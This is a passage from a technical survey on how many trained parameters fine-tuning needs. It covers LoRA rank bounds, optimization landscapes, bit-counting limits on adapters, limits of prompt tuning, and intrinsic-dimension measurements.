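The effect of limiting the rank depends on how evenly the singular values of Θ are distributed. If Θ has 100 equal singular values, a rank-8 adapter can remove only 8 percent of their sum, so the bound stays at 92 percent of its value for an untrained adapter. If one singular value makes up nearly all of the sum, a rank-1 adapter can reduce the bound almost to zero. A low-rank adapter therefore certainly fails on a task that needs many independent and equally important corrections, provided nothing else in the model can compensate for the missing ones. In a deep network, other layers may make some of the corrections or be insensitive to part of the error, and then the bound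 no longer applies.

### Error at each rank in one attention head

*How Much Rank Does LoRA Need?* (Conangla Planes, 2026) gives upper and lower bounds for the attention head, a component of real transformers. For each token, a head computes a query and scores the available tokens by comparing the query with their keys. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, which determine how much the head draws on each token. Conangla Planes assumes that a good unrestricted change Δ to the head's query matrix is already known, and asks how closely a rank-r change can reproduce the resulting probabilities on inputs from a given task.

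The answer depends on a weighted version of Δ:

D* = G^(1/2) Δ Σ^(1/2)

Σ describes which directions the task's queries use, and G describes how strongly the task's keys respond to each direction. Let T_r be the sum of the squares of all but the r largest singular values of D*. This is the same kind of formula as the one for a single layer's prediction error, with the keys determining which output errors matter. T_r is the average squared error in the scores that remains after the best rank-r update. (Adding the same constant to every score does not count as an error, since softmax ignores it.)

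Directions that the task never uses therefore require no rank. Suppose that Δ is diag(10, 1), but no query in the task has any component in the first direction. A rank-1 update chosen by the singular values of Δ would keep the first direction, which would have no effect. The weighted matrix leaves that direction out, and a rank-1 update that keeps the second direction reproduces the target's attention exactly.

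Conangla Planes then turns errors in the scores into errors in the probabilities, which he measures by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. The smallest average divergence at rank r satisfies

c × min(T_r, √T_r) ≤ error ≤ min(T_r/4, √(2T_r))

If the upper bound is below a developer's tolerance, an adequate rank-r update exists. The lower bound applies to every rank-r update, so if it exceeds the tolerance, rank r is too low.

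The theorem's two bounds can leave a wide range of ranks undecided. The constant c shrinks with the smallest probability that the target gives to any token. In Conangla Planes's example, where that probability is 0.01, the constants in the two bounds can differ by a factor of about 20,000. If T_r is 0.04, the error then lies between about 0.000003 and 0.01. Longer texts widen this gap. With 1,000 tokens, the smallest probability is at most 0.001, which raises the factor to at least 200,000 if nothing else changes. An alternative lower bound, which uses only the tokens that receive most of the attention, may be more useful when those tokens are few.

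Softmax can also reduce the rank a head needs. For two tokens, scores of (10, 0) and (20, 0) both give the first token more than 99.99 percent of the attention. A low-rank update can therefore approximate the target's attention by making some scores extremely large, without matching the target's scores. Conangla Planes constructs a family of tasks in which matching the scores exactly requires rank k, while rank k − ⌊k/3⌋ comes arbitrarily close to the limiting attention probabilities. For k = 9, the rank drops from 9 to 6, and in this family it cannot drop further. In another family it drops from 7 to 4. These are artificial examples, and nobody has shown that ordinary language data behaves the same way.

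Developers often adapt the key matrix as well as the query matrix. The combined change to the scores then has rank at most the sum of the two updates' ranks, as in Zeng and Lee's proof. But separate query and key updates cannot produce every change of that rank, and the extra error may be large and hard to compute. LoRA also usually makes one update to a query matrix that many heads share, so a single direction can serve several heads at once.

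These bounds cover one layer's attention probabilities, not the model's final loss, because later layers may amplify or cancel an error. The main theorem treats queries and keys as statistically independent, although a model computes both from the same text. A second version drops this assumption but needs other constants, which are hard to verify. Conangla Planes has not tested how tight the bounds are on trained heads. A developer must already have the unrestricted update to apply the bounds, so they can be used to find how far that update could be compressed, but not to choose the right rank for a task before anyone has solved it.

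### When training finds a low-rank solution

Splitting the update into B and A makes training harder to analyse, even when both are single numbers. Suppose a weight change w should equal 1 and the loss is (w − 1)². Training w directly is easy because the loss always slopes down towards its minimum at w = 1. If w is the product ba, the loss becomes (ba − 1)², whose slope is zero when a and b are both zero, so training that started there would never move. LoRA's usual start avoids this point because only b is zero, but if a is tiny, progress is slow at first.

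In larger models, training could also end at a spurious local minimum, where every small change to the weights raises the loss even though better weights exist. Jang, Lee and Ryu (2024), in *LoRA Training in the NTK Regime has No Spurious Local Minima*, study when this can happen. They assume the neural tangent kernel (NTK) regime, in which fine-tuning changes the weights so little that the outputs change in proportion. The Jacobian argument relies on the same linear approximation. Earlier experiments suggest that this regime describes many language tasks, though not all, when developers phrase the task as a prompt that resembles the pretraining data.

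With N training examples and K outputs per example, Jang and colleagues first show that full fine-tuning has an optimal solution whose rank r satisfies

r(r + 1)/2 ≤ KN

The proof is again a counting argument. Once the problem is rewritten in terms of symmetric matrices, a solution of rank r can vary in r(r + 1)/2 independent ways without using any new directions. The training data determines only KN outputs. If there are more ways to vary the solution than outputs, some variation leaves every output unchanged, and the solution can be changed in that way until its rank drops. Repeating this brings the rank down to the limit. The limit grows with the square root of the number of examples, so four times as much data roughly doubles it.

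They then show that if r(r + 1)/2 is greater than KN, LoRA has no spurious local minima, so gradient descent can end only at an optimal solution. The theorem applies exactly only when a tiny random term is added to the loss. For the ordinary loss, it shows only that we should not expect spurious minima. With 32 examples and two outputs, KN is 64, and rank 11 is enough because 11 × 12/2 = 66. With 10,000 examples and 10 outputs, the smallest rank that meets the condition is 447.

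In text generation, a language model scores every token in its vocabulary, so K might be 100,000. A single answer of 100 tokens then has 10 million outputs, and the formula gives a rank of about 4,472, which is more than a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix can have. The theorem therefore cannot explain LoRA's success on such data, but it doesn't show that LoRA struggles there either, because its condition is sufficient rather than necessary.

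Jang and colleagues tested the prediction on six language tasks with 32 examples each, using a linearized version of the text model RoBERTa-base. LoRA reached the same training loss as full fine-tuning but took longer at lower ranks. They found the same pattern in small image and speech tests. Their proof rules out spurious minima but not flat regions, and they suspect that a low rank creates more flat regions. A very low rank may therefore slow training even when it can represent the solution. Speed also depends on other settings, and Thinking Machines found that LoRA's performance suffers more than full fine-tuning's with large batches of training examples.

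Liu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *On the Optimization Landscape of Low Rank Adaptation Methods*, do not use the linear approximation, and the rank they find sufficient is much larger. For a network with l hidden layers, m outputs and n examples, they prove that LoRA has no spurious minima if its rank is at least 2m(n + 1)^(2l). With one hidden layer, two outputs and 32 examples, this is 4,356, compared with 11 from Jang and colleagues' formula. With two hidden layers, it is over four million. The corresponding condition for full training is a network width of at least 2m(n + 1)^l, which is 132 in the example with one hidden layer.

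Liu and colleagues also compare the regions around the starting point where they can prove that training converges quickly. In these regions, the slope stays large whenever the loss is large, so training cannot stall. The provable region is much smaller for LoRA than for full training, and they conclude that LoRA has the worse loss landscape, which would explain its slower training. This conclusion fits the experiments, but it doesn't follow from the theorems, which give only sufficient conditions. The stricter condition for LoRA may only mean that LoRA is harder to analyse.

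The model must also work on new examples, so a low training loss is not enough. Jang and colleagues bound the extra loss on new data by a quantity that grows with the size of the ideal update and shrinks as 1/√N. *Tight Sample Complexity for Low-Rank Adaptation* gives a faster rate under different assumptions. For a d by d matrix and n examples, the extra loss is at most of order rd log(n)/n, and in the worst case no method can do better than order rd/n when the true update has rank r. Going from rank 8 to rank 64 makes the upper bound eight times larger for the same number of examples.

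A higher rank than the task needs can therefore do harm. Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis of the LoRA Fine-Tuning Landscape*, cite a possible case. After fine-tuning on 15,000 examples, Microsoft's Phi-3 model averaged 81.8 percent on eight commonsense tests at rank 16 and 80.3 percent at rank 32. A difference this small could have other causes, such as a learning rate that suited one rank better than the other.

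### Beyond the linear approximation

Rushka and Klabjan (2026), in *Rank-Accuracy Trade-off for LoRA*, solve the training process exactly for two simple losses, using gradient flow, an idealized form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The first loss is half the squared distance between a given n by n matrix and the product BA. With suitable starting values for B and A, training converges to the best rank-r approximation of the matrix, so only the rank limits the result. The final loss is half the sum of the squares of the singular values beyond the first r. However, the starting values come from the matrix itself and are not LoRA's usual ones.

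The second loss depends only on the trace, which is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Here LoRA reaches zero loss at every rank, including rank 1, from its usual random start. Yet it ends far from the weights that full training finds. The expected squared distance between the two solutions, relative to the squared size of the full-training solution, is

(n² + n − 2)/(nr + 2)

For n = 100, this is 99 at rank 1 and about 12.6 at rank 8. The rank-1 solution is typically about ten times as far from the full solution as the full solution is from zero, but its loss is just as low.

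For real networks, theorists need some assumption about the shape of the loss. Kim, Kim and Ryu (2025), in *LoRA Training Provably Converges to a Low-Rank Global Minimum*, assume that full fine-tuning has an optimal solution of rank no higher than LoRA's, and that the loss curves upwards around it. If the upper limit on this curvature, considering only low-rank changes, is less than twice the lower limit, every point where training can settle is optimal. Otherwise bad solutions may exist, but they must use the full LoRA rank and lie far from the optimum. Kim and colleagues call this failing "loudly", because a developer could recognize it from the size of the update.

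LoRA's usual settings make such failures unlikely. The update starts at zero, whereas the bad solutions are large. Developers commonly use weight decay, which penalizes large trained parameters. Applied to A and B, it has the same effect as penalizing the sum of the singular values of BA, which tends to push the small ones to zero. Kim and colleagues tested this with rank-8 LoRA on RoBERTa-base and a sentiment task. From the usual start, training reached a small, low-rank solution. It got stuck at a large, high-rank solution with poor test accuracy when started from large random values, but not from smaller ones.

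The assumption that a low-rank solution exists depends heavily on weight decay. When Kim and colleagues fully fine-tuned RoBERTa-base without weight decay, the highest rank among the changed matrices was 749, almost the full width of 768. It fell to 107 with weight decay of 0.001, to 5 with 0.005 and to 3 with 0.01. An image model showed the same trend, from 752 without weight decay to 4 with 0.003. These results don't establish whether a low-rank solution exists without weight decay. Full fine-tuning without it doesn't favor a low-rank solution over an equally good high-rank one, so it could reach a rank of 749 even if a low-rank solution existed.

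The curvature measurements are less favourable to the theory. To rule out bad solutions entirely, the ratio β/α has to be below 2. For the worst matrix, Kim and colleagues estimated it at 8.0 for rank 8, 18.7 for rank 16 and 321 for rank 32. At rank 64, α was negative, so the theorem no longer applied. They suggest that low ranks may produce a better-behaved loss, whereas Jang and colleagues found that low ranks train more slowly. Both can be true, because a loss with fewer places for training to get stuck can still have long flat regions that slow it down.

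Zhang and colleagues prove that extra rank can make up for uneven curvature, for the cross-entropy loss that language models normally use and an update to one matrix. In terms of the same two limits, their sufficient condition is

r/r* > (β/α − 1)²

When β/α is 2, any rank above the solution's rank r* is enough, which roughly matches the earlier threshold. When β/α is 3, LoRA needs a rank above 4r*. The condition again assumes that an optimal low-rank solution exists, so it concerns only the extra rank that helps training find that solution.

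Kim and colleagues measured a curvature ratio of 8.0, at which the condition requires about 49 times the rank of the solution, or roughly rank 148 for a solution of rank 3. Raising the rank that far would probably make the ratio much worse, so the condition might never hold. The comparison is rough because the two papers define their curvature limits differently, but it suggests that these theorems don't yet cover ordinary fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues instead propose improving the ratio through the choice of data, for instance by selecting examples that differ more from each other in the model's internal representations.

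In *Low-rank fine-tuning lies between lazy training and feature learning* (2025), Dayi and Chen avoid assumptions about curvature by studying a much smaller model. They start from a two-layer network with k hidden units and d inputs, and create a target by adding a rank-1 change to its first layer. This change can be as large as the original weights, so the linear approximation fails. They then train a copy of the original network on random inputs, with the target's outputs as labels. An earlier version, *Gradient dynamics for low-rank fine-tuning beyond kernels* (2024), shows that if the original units respond to perpendicular input directions, training finds the target's direction to within an error ε in about dk⁴/ε⁴ steps, ignoring logarithmic factors.

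The rank-1 change has the form cuᵀ, where u is a direction in the inputs and c determines how much each hidden unit responds to it. Dayi and Chen train only u and fix c at random values, about half of which are wrong. Training still finds u, after which c is easy to learn. The proof assumes that u is perpendicular to every direction the original network uses and that the size of the change is known. Without the first assumption, the problem can have several optimal solutions. The proof doesn't cover practical LoRA, which trains both factors together.

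Dayi and Chen also show that pretraining can make the target much easier to learn. For some networks, fine-tuning takes a number of steps roughly proportional to d, while learning the same target from scratch takes far more work with a broad class of algorithms that resemble noisy gradient descent. With d = 1,000, learning from scratch can take on the order of a million queries to the data, unless each query is accurate to about one part in a thousand, and for other networks it takes even more. Dayi and Chen chose a target that a rank-1 change can produce, so the rank-1 restriction does not limit what fine-tuning can learn in this setting.

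## What a handful of parameters can and cannot specify

The theorems about rank treat every trained parameter as an exact real number, but computers store each one in a fixed number of bits, usually 16 or 32. This alone limits what an adapter can specify, whatever its form or training algorithm.

### Counting bits

An adapter with d trained parameters of b bits each has at most 2^(bd) settings, and each setting turns the frozen model into one function. Fine-tuning can therefore produce at most 2^(bd) functions, and the trained adapter can store at most bd bits of information about the training data.

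Researchers have used reinforcement learning to improve a language model by training only 13 parameters. At 16 bits each, these hold at most 13 × 16 = 208 bits, or 26 bytes. That is enough to store six random ten-digit telephone numbers, at about 33 bits each. The parameters have at most 2^208 possible settings, or about 4 × 10^62. If every training example has a yes-or-no label, n examples have 2^n possible labelings. Once n exceeds 208, there are more labelings than settings, so the model cannot fit every labeling. With 308 random labels, the chance that any setting fits them all is at most one in 2^100.

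Allowing the adapter some mistakes lets it fit more examples, but the number is still limited. If it may get a tenth of the labels wrong, each function covers every labeling that differs from its own answers on at most a tenth of the examples. With that allowance, 208 bits are still too few to cover every labeling of more than 391 examples.

Training only a few parameters does not limit how complicated the resulting function can be. A frozen model could contain two complete programs, one for translating and one for playing chess, and a single trained bit could switch between them. Whether a few parameters are enough depends on how many bits it takes to pick out the desired behaviour, given everything the frozen model already computes. If the model can already solve a kind of problem, but only unreliably, a few dozen bits might make it reliable. Teaching it a thousand arbitrary facts takes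 thousands of bits, because nothing in the frozen weights helps predict those facts.

The bound covers only information stored in the adapter. If a developer tries 1,000 random maps P and keeps the one that fits the data best, that choice adds up to 10 bits. The adapter can also hold less information than the bound allows, because many settings can give the same function, as with LoRA's interchangeable pairs of B and A, and because training usually stores far fewer bits per parameter than the number format can hold.

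### One number with unlimited digits

An exact real number has infinitely many digits, so a single exact parameter could hold any amount of data. Boué (2019), in *Real numbers, data science and chaos*, shows how to do this for any dataset. He scales the data to lie between 0 and 1, rounds each value to τ binary digits, and joins all the digits end to end to form one number, α. To recover the value in position k, counting from zero, one multiplies α by 2^(kτ) and drops the whole-number part.

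The values 0.625 and 0.375 are 0.101 and 0.011 in binary. Joining the digits after the point gives 0.101011, or 0.671875 in decimal, which is already close to the first value. Multiplying by 8 gives 5.375, and dropping the 5 leaves 0.375, the second value.

Boué also gives a smooth version of the decoder:

f(x) = sin²(2^(xτ) arcsin √α)

Here x is the position of the value in the dataset. With a suitable α, this formula reproduces the outline of an animal or a recording of a voice saying "Hello world".

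The counting bound still holds because α needs so many digits. To encode 1,000 values at 8 bits each, α must be accurate to about 8,000 binary digits, or 2,400 decimal digits. An ordinary 16-bit parameter could hold only two of those values. The formula also learns no pattern in the data. Past the end of the dataset, the leftover digits of α determine its output, and Boué confirms on a time series that it predicts nothing.

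The curve that α traces through the space of possible datasets comes within 2^(−τ) of every point without filling the space, which is close enough to reproduce any dataset to τ binary digits. The curve must turn back and forth extremely densely to do this. In the simple decoder, the value in position k changes 2^(kτ) times as fast as α does. With τ = 8, this factor is 2^7,992 for the last of 1,000 values, so gradient descent could not find α.

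### Networks with few target-dependent parameters

Shen, Yang and Zhang (2021), in *Deep Network Approximation in Terms of Intrinsic Parameters*, use a similar idea in a ReLU network, in a setting much closer to fine-tuning. They freeze almost the whole network and use the same frozen part for every target function. Only n + 2 numbers depend on the target. If the target takes q inputs between 0 and 1 and its slope never exceeds λ, the average error is at most

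5λ√q × 2^(−n)

Each extra parameter halves this limit. By contrast, the best possible error of a ReLU network with n weights in total shrinks only as about n^(−2/q), which is very slow when the number of inputs, q, is large.

The frozen network first identifies which of 2^(qn) small cubes contains the input. Each of the n key parameters stores one binary digit of the target's value for every cube. Multiplication shifts the relevant digits into place, and a second frozen network extracts them and combines them into the value. The other two trained parameters set the scale and offset of the output.

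With two inputs and n = 10, the network has 12 trained numbers and an error of at most about 0.007λ. Each of the ten key numbers can need 2^21 binary digits, for a total of up to about 21 million bits. A table with a ten-bit value for each of the roughly one million squares would take up about half as much. The frozen parts have up to 17 million and 336 million parameters. With ten inputs, each key number could need 2^101 binary digits, more than any computer could store. The construction reduces the number of trained parameters but not the information they must hold, which still grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

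Shen and colleagues extend this idea by showing that three trained parameters are enough for any chosen accuracy if one of them stores everything. They call this version purely theoretical because of the precision it needs. They prove that suitable values exist but leave open whether training could find them.

In their experiments, they trained a small image classifier on five of the ten classes in a dataset, froze most of it, and then trained about 89,000 of its 2.2 million parameters on all ten classes. Accuracy on handwritten digits was 99.62 percent, compared with 99.64 percent when they trained all the parameters. On images of clothing, it was 93.60 percent, compared with 94.58 percent. These results support partial fine-tuning in general, but they don't test the construction, because 89,000 parameters are more than a handful and the frozen part came from normal training.

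### Parameters that vary continuously with the target

*Neural Network Approximation* (2020) points out that a one-parameter curve that passes close to every target is useless for fitting, because a tiny change in the parameter generally changes the output a great deal. *Optimal Stable Nonlinear Approximation* (2020) considers it essentially impossible to find the right point on such a curve numerically. Both works therefore examine how parameters are chosen as well as which functions they can produce.

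One mild requirement is that the parameters depend continuously on the target, so that a small enough change in the target causes only a small change in the parameters. Boué's encoding violates this because a tiny change in the first data value can alter its last stored digit, which makes α jump by 2^(−τ). This jump leaves the later values intact only because their digits stay exactly the same.

With this requirement, DeVore, Howard and Micchelli proved in 1989 that the number of parameters must grow quickly with accuracy. *Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU networks* (2016) restates their theorem for functions of q inputs whose derivatives up to order s are bounded. To approximate every such function with an error of at most ε, one needs at least

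c × ε^(−q/s)

parameters, where c is a constant that does not depend on ε. With ten inputs and s = 1, halving the error requires 1,024 times as many parameters. For much smoother functions, with s = 10, it requires only twice as many. The theorem allows any rule at all for turning parameters into functions, so it applies to every frozen network, however large and however cleverly someone designed it.

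The case of a single parameter shows why continuity matters. Suppose some of the targets form a circle, with each target f opposite its negative, −f. Moving halfway round the circle swaps f and −f, so the difference between their parameter values changes sign. If the parameter varies continuously with the target, that difference must be zero somewhere along the way. There, the model computes the same function for a target and its negative, so its error on at least one of them is at least as large as the target itself. With more parameters, the same argument works on a sphere of higher dimension.

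Fine-tuning often meets the continuity requirement, because if the loss is smooth, a fixed number of gradient steps from a fixed start produces parameters that depend continuously on the training labels. The best possible parameters can jump as the target changes, even for shallow networks. Training may therefore fail to find parameters that fit a target well, even when they exist.

The theorem concerns a method that must learn every function in a very large class. The tasks developers choose for fine-tuning may form a much smaller class, and most of them may be close to what the model already does. If so, a few well-placed parameters could be enough, without extra information encoded in their digits.

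Even without the continuity requirement, a ReLU network with exact weights can fit arbitrary labels on only a limited number of inputs. Its VC dimension is the largest number of inputs to which it can assign every combination of yes-or-no labels. *Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU networks* uses a known result that the VC dimension is at most a constant times W², where W is the total number of weights. Frozen weights count towards W, so the three-parameter construction needs a larger frozen network as the amount of data grows. Boué's formula is not subject to this limit because it uses a sine instead of ReLUs.

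### Scales and biases

Normalization-only tuning trains only one or two numbers for each unit in a layer. In *The Expressive Power of Tuning Only the Normalization Layers*, Giannou and colleagues prove that this is enough to make a random ReLU network reproduce any target network that is smaller by a factor of about the square root of the random network's width. Counting parameters gives the same factor. A layer of width 4,096 has 4,096 scaling factors, which equals the number of weights (64 × 64) in a layer 64 times narrower. The scaling factors can therefore specify the smaller network, but there are far too few of them to specify an arbitrary network of the original width.

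Biases can do something similar. A very negative bias switches a ReLU unit off for every input in a bounded range. If a random hidden layer is wide enough, some of its units will have weights close to those of any given modest network, and several similar units can together supply a larger weight. The biases can switch off all the other units and give the useful ones the right thresholds. A wide enough random layer with trained biases can therefore approximate any continuous function.

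These constructions use training mainly to select from a large supply of random parts, most of which may go unused. A pretrained model has a fixed width, so it may lack the parts that an arbitrary task requires. Its parts are also far from random, so they are probably more useful than random parts for language tasks but less useful for imitating an arbitrary network.

### Prompts for a specially built transformer

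The theorem that some transformer can imitate any function with bounded slope, given the right prompt, also depends on the frozen network. To prove this, *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* first rounds every input and output to a grid. This leaves only finitely many possible functions, so each can have its own prompt. The paper then constructs a transformer that recognizes the prompt and returns the matching function's outputs.

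Such prompts can be very long. Suppose the text has two tokens, each token consists of two numbers, and each number can take ten values on the grid. There are then 10^4 possible inputs and 10^4 possible outputs for each, which makes 10^40,000 functions. One prompt vector on the same grid can take only 100 values, so for every function to have its own prompt, some prompts must contain at least 20,000 vectors. The counting bound still applies, but the bits are in the prompt's length instead of in the digits of one number.

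For a given transformer layer, by contrast, the same work constructs a dataset of two examples that no prompt, however long, can make the layer memorize. The examples end in the same token, x₀, but begin with different ones, and the layer has to give different outputs at x₀. The prompt contributes the same vector v at x₀ in both examples, because this contribution depends only on x₀ and the prompt. The layer then mixes v with the contribution from the rest of the text. The examples are chosen so that v would have to lie in one set of directions to produce the correct output for the first example, and in a second, non-overlapping set for the other. The proof assumes full-rank attention matrices and enough dimensions per token. Four dimensions are enough if the layer's feed-forward part always gives different outputs for different inputs.

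The researchers also trained prompts on three such datasets, with ten numbers per token. Beyond a certain prompt length, adding vectors no longer reduced the error. Training the feed-forward part, either directly or with a rank-2 LoRA, brought the error almost to zero. Here the prompts failed because of how they act on the layer, not because they had too few parameters.

When both methods can fit the data, the comparison is less clear. For some datasets of n examples, prompt tuning needs at least n vectors, or nD numbers for tokens of width D. LoRA can memorize n examples with a number of parameters also proportional to nD, if the feed-forward part has at least n hidden units. Because both bounds grow at the same rate, they don't show that LoRA generally needs fewer parameters. Prompts may still need many more, since their bound is only a minimum.

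### Universality for some models and limits for a given one

The two theorems about prompts are compatible because one establishes only that there is a frozen transformer for which every target function has a suitable prompt. The other establishes that, for a given frozen layer, some target has no suitable prompt.

What a single trained number z can specify depends on the frozen model. If the model computes zx, then z only changes the slope of a line through zero, and no value of z makes the model compute x². If the model is Boué's decoder, z can specify any finite table of values to any fixed accuracy, because the decoder uses z as a program to run instead of just multiplying by it. A pretrained language model is somewhere in between, since it can follow many instructions but nobody trained it to act as an interpreter for arbitrary functions.

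Petrov, Torr and Bibi argue that prefixes cannot change how an attention head divides its attention among the words of the text. This holds within one layer if its input stays the same, but a prefix in one layer changes the inputs to the next, and so can change how later layers divide their attention. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* reports that prefixes considerably changed the attention patterns of large language models but performed poorly. It attributes the poor performance to the prefix and the text competing for attention. If a head gave equal attention to everything, a ten-vector prefix would receive 10 percent of the attention with a 90-token text, but only 0.1 percent with a 9,990-token text. A longer prefix would have more influence on the long text but would crowd out the short one.

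*Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* also gives a condition under which prompt tuning a deep transformer has limits. If every attention and feed-forward block brings any two inputs closer together, then adding each block's input to its output, as transformers do, makes the whole network invertible. An invertible network can't give two different inputs the same output, so no prompt can make it memorize a dataset in which two inputs share an output. Large prompt vectors can break the condition. When the researchers tuned a prompt for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, the prompt vectors grew larger until the loss levelled off. They would be expected to grow if small vectors were too restrictive, but they may also grow for other reasons.

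Each extra vector adds a fixed number of bits, so the information in a prompt can grow at most in proportion to its length. A transformer may not be able to use all of it. Meyer and colleagues proved in 2025 that a transformer can retain only a limited amount of information, however long its context.

The limits are stricter for prompts made of ordinary text. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that for certain sets of questions, no single transformer can be steered to every possible set of answers if the prompt's length is at most polynomial in the length of the longest answer. This is unsurprising, because a finite vocabulary allows only finitely many prompts of limited length, and a long list of questions can have far more sets of answers. Finding a good prompt is also hard. Even for one question and one answer, deciding whether any prompt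 achieves a given loss is NP-complete, so no efficient general method exists unless one also exists for a large class of difficult problems.

### Prompts as evidence about the task

*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Li and colleagues, 2025) relates the limits of prompting to what a model learned in pretraining. When a model pretrained on many tasks begins a text, it is uncertain which task the text comes from. The best strategy is to assign each task a probability, update these probabilities as the text continues, and combine the predictions for all the tasks, weighted by their probabilities. On this account, a prompt is evidence about the task. It can raise the probability of one pretraining task almost to certainty, but it cannot supply a task that had no probability in pretraining and requires new behaviour.

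A tuned prompt may also fail to prepare the model for a mixture of familiar tasks. Genewein and colleagues trained small networks on sequences of coin flips, each from a coin whose bias was drawn uniformly at random. They then tuned prompts for two targets. For the first, a single coin that came up heads 20 percent of the time, a prompt of six trained vectors was enough for nearly ideal predictions.

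For the second target, each sequence came from one of two coins, with a 20 or an 80 percent chance of heads. No prompt gave ideal predictions, although the networks had seen coins of both kinds in pretraining. An ideal predictor for this target assigns probability to only those two biases. But if a model starts with all biases equally likely, any series of observed flips leaves it with a probability distribution over biases that has a single peak.

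Suppose the network is an ideal predictor for its pretraining data. With no prompt, it gives the next flip an 11/12 chance of heads, or about 92 percent, after ten heads in a row. An ideal predictor for the two coins would give 80 percent, since neither coin lands heads more often than that. A prompt of three heads and three tails corrects most of this error, lowering the prediction to 78 percent, but it makes earlier predictions too close to 50 percent. After a single head, the network now gives 56 percent, while the ideal predictor would give 68. Training the weights can solve the problem because it changes how the network updates its predictions as well as where it starts.

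The theory describes an ideal predictor that reads ordinary tokens, but trained vectors can push a real network into internal states that no text would produce. Genewein and colleagues found that such vectors could make even an untrained transformer predict well. The theory therefore does not strictly limit prompt tuning, although trained vectors did not overcome the two-coin problem either. For large language models, it is also hard to tell which tasks are new, because nobody has a list of the tasks that pretraining covered.

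### How many labels LoRA can fit

*Why LoRA Resists Label Noise* (Steele, 2026) uses the number of dimensions in a LoRA update to limit how many arbitrarily labeled examples it can fit. If the inputs have no special coincidences, each example puts at least one constraint on the update. A rank-r update to a d by k matrix has r(d + k − r) dimensions, so it cannot fit every possible labeling of more than that many examples. For a rank-8 update to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, the limit is 65,472 examples.

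The argument is about matching exact output values. Steele accepts that it is only a qualitative guide for classification, where the right class just needs the highest score. Counting bits gives a looser but still firm limit for classification. The same adapter holds at most 1,048,576 bits, so it cannot fit every yes-or-no labeling of more examples than that. Neither bound implies that LoRA can memorize every dataset below the limit.

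A model's inability to memorize arbitrary labels can be useful when some labels are wrong, because fitting most random mistakes takes a separate adjustment for each one. Steele trains a low-rank and a high-rank adapter on the same data and flags the examples that only the high-rank one fits well. On AG News, a dataset of news articles sorted by topic, this method detected wrong labels with an F1 score of 91.1 percent, which combines the share of flagged labels that are wrong with the share of wrong labels that are flagged.

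This is good evidence that rank affects memorization, but not that the low-rank adapter had reached its capacity. Steele also argues that models learn shared patterns before individual mistakes. If a low-rank adapter only learns the mistakes more slowly, the two adapters would disagree in the same way, and longer training might remove the difference.

### Learning from few examples

An adapter that can fit fewer functions has less opportunity to fit accidents in its training data. The bit count turns this into a guarantee. Suppose that a developer fixes the frozen model first and then draws n training examples at random. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error rate on new examples from the same source exceeds the training error rate by at most

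√((bd ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

For 208 bits, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the gap is at most 8.6 percentage points. For the rank-8 adapter's million bits, the formula gives about 600 percentage points, which guarantees nothing. Large adapters often do well on new examples, so a missing guarantee is not evidence of failure. The formula also shows why Boué's single parameter fails to generalize, since the bound depends on the parameter's 8,000 bits, not on the number of parameters.

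More specific results for LoRA weigh the benefit of a small class against the risk that it leaves out the right answer. For the squared-error loss, Steele divides the expected error into a part that falls as the rank rises, because LoRA can represent the target better, and a part that grows with rd/n, because there are more parameters to estimate from n examples. Wrong labels increase the second part. If a share η of the labels is wrong, the best rank is proportional to

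(n / (d(1 + η)))^(1/(2α + 1))

where a larger α means that a low-rank update can approximate the target more easily. With α = 1, having eight times as much data doubles the best rank. Going from no wrong labels to 40 percent lowers it by only about 11 percent, so in this formula the amount of data matters much more than its quality.

*Tight Sample Complexity for Low-Rank Adaptation* works through a case in which the true update is known. It is a 512 by 512 matrix with eight nonzero singular values, all equal to 1, and is estimated from 10,000 noisy examples. Ignoring constant factors, each direction of the true update that the adapter's rank is too low to include adds 0.5 to the error, and each unit of rank adds 512/10,000, or about 0.05, of estimation error. The total is about 0.4 at rank 8, 2.2 at rank 4 and 3.3 at rank 64. Rank 4 therefore has a lower error than rank 64, even though only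 rank 64 can represent the true update. With a million examples, the estimation error almost disappears, and the total falls to about 0.03 at rank 64 but is still 2.0 at rank 4.

Allowing extra rank increases the error when the update is chosen only to minimize training loss, because the spare directions fit noise. The paper shows that also penalizing the sum of the update's singular values can avoid nearly all of this extra error, so that the error depends on the true rank rather than the allowed rank. Given this result, the paper's theorem that no method can avoid an error that grows with the allowed rank can be right only when the allowed rank equals the true rank. Weight decay on A and B penalizes the same sum, so ordinary LoRA training may already avoid part of the extra error.

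In 168 training runs with the text models DistilBERT and RoBERTa, the loss on held-out data was lowest at an intermediate rank and rose at higher ones. This happened in all three combinations of model and task, and the rise was statistically significant in two. The theory that predicts this pattern assumes that some low-rank update achieves the best possible result and that the loss is roughly quadratic around it. A task that needs many independent corrections would break the first assumption, and raising the rank could then keep lowering the held-out loss as long as there was enough data.

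## How few trained parameters a task needs

Researchers have measured how many trained parameters a real task needs by training fewer and fewer until the score drops, since the theorems don't establish this number. Li and colleagues introduced the best-known method in 2018, and Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020) applied it to pretrained language models in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*. Both papers used networks that were tiny by today's standards, and most of their tasks required only a single label as output. Later work has changed both the measure and some of the conclusions.

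### Random subspace training

Li and colleagues start with a toy problem whose intrinsic dimension is easy to work out. A list of 1,000 numbers has to satisfy ten conditions: the first 100 numbers must add up to 1, the next 100 to 2, and so on up to 10. Each condition removes one dimension from the set of solutions, leaving 990. A random ten-dimensional subspace almost always intersects this set, but a random nine-dimensional one almost never does. Similarly, in three-dimensional space, a random plane almost always cuts a given line, but two random lines almost never touch. The toy problem's intrinsic dimension is therefore 10, although it has 1,000 variables.

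Nobody can work out the set of solutions for a neural network, so researchers find the intrinsic dimension by trial and error. They choose a value of d, fill the matrix P in θ₀ + Pz with random numbers, scale each column to length 1, train z and record the score. They then repeat the process with larger values of d. The intrinsic dimension is the smallest d that reaches 90 percent of the score of ordinary training.

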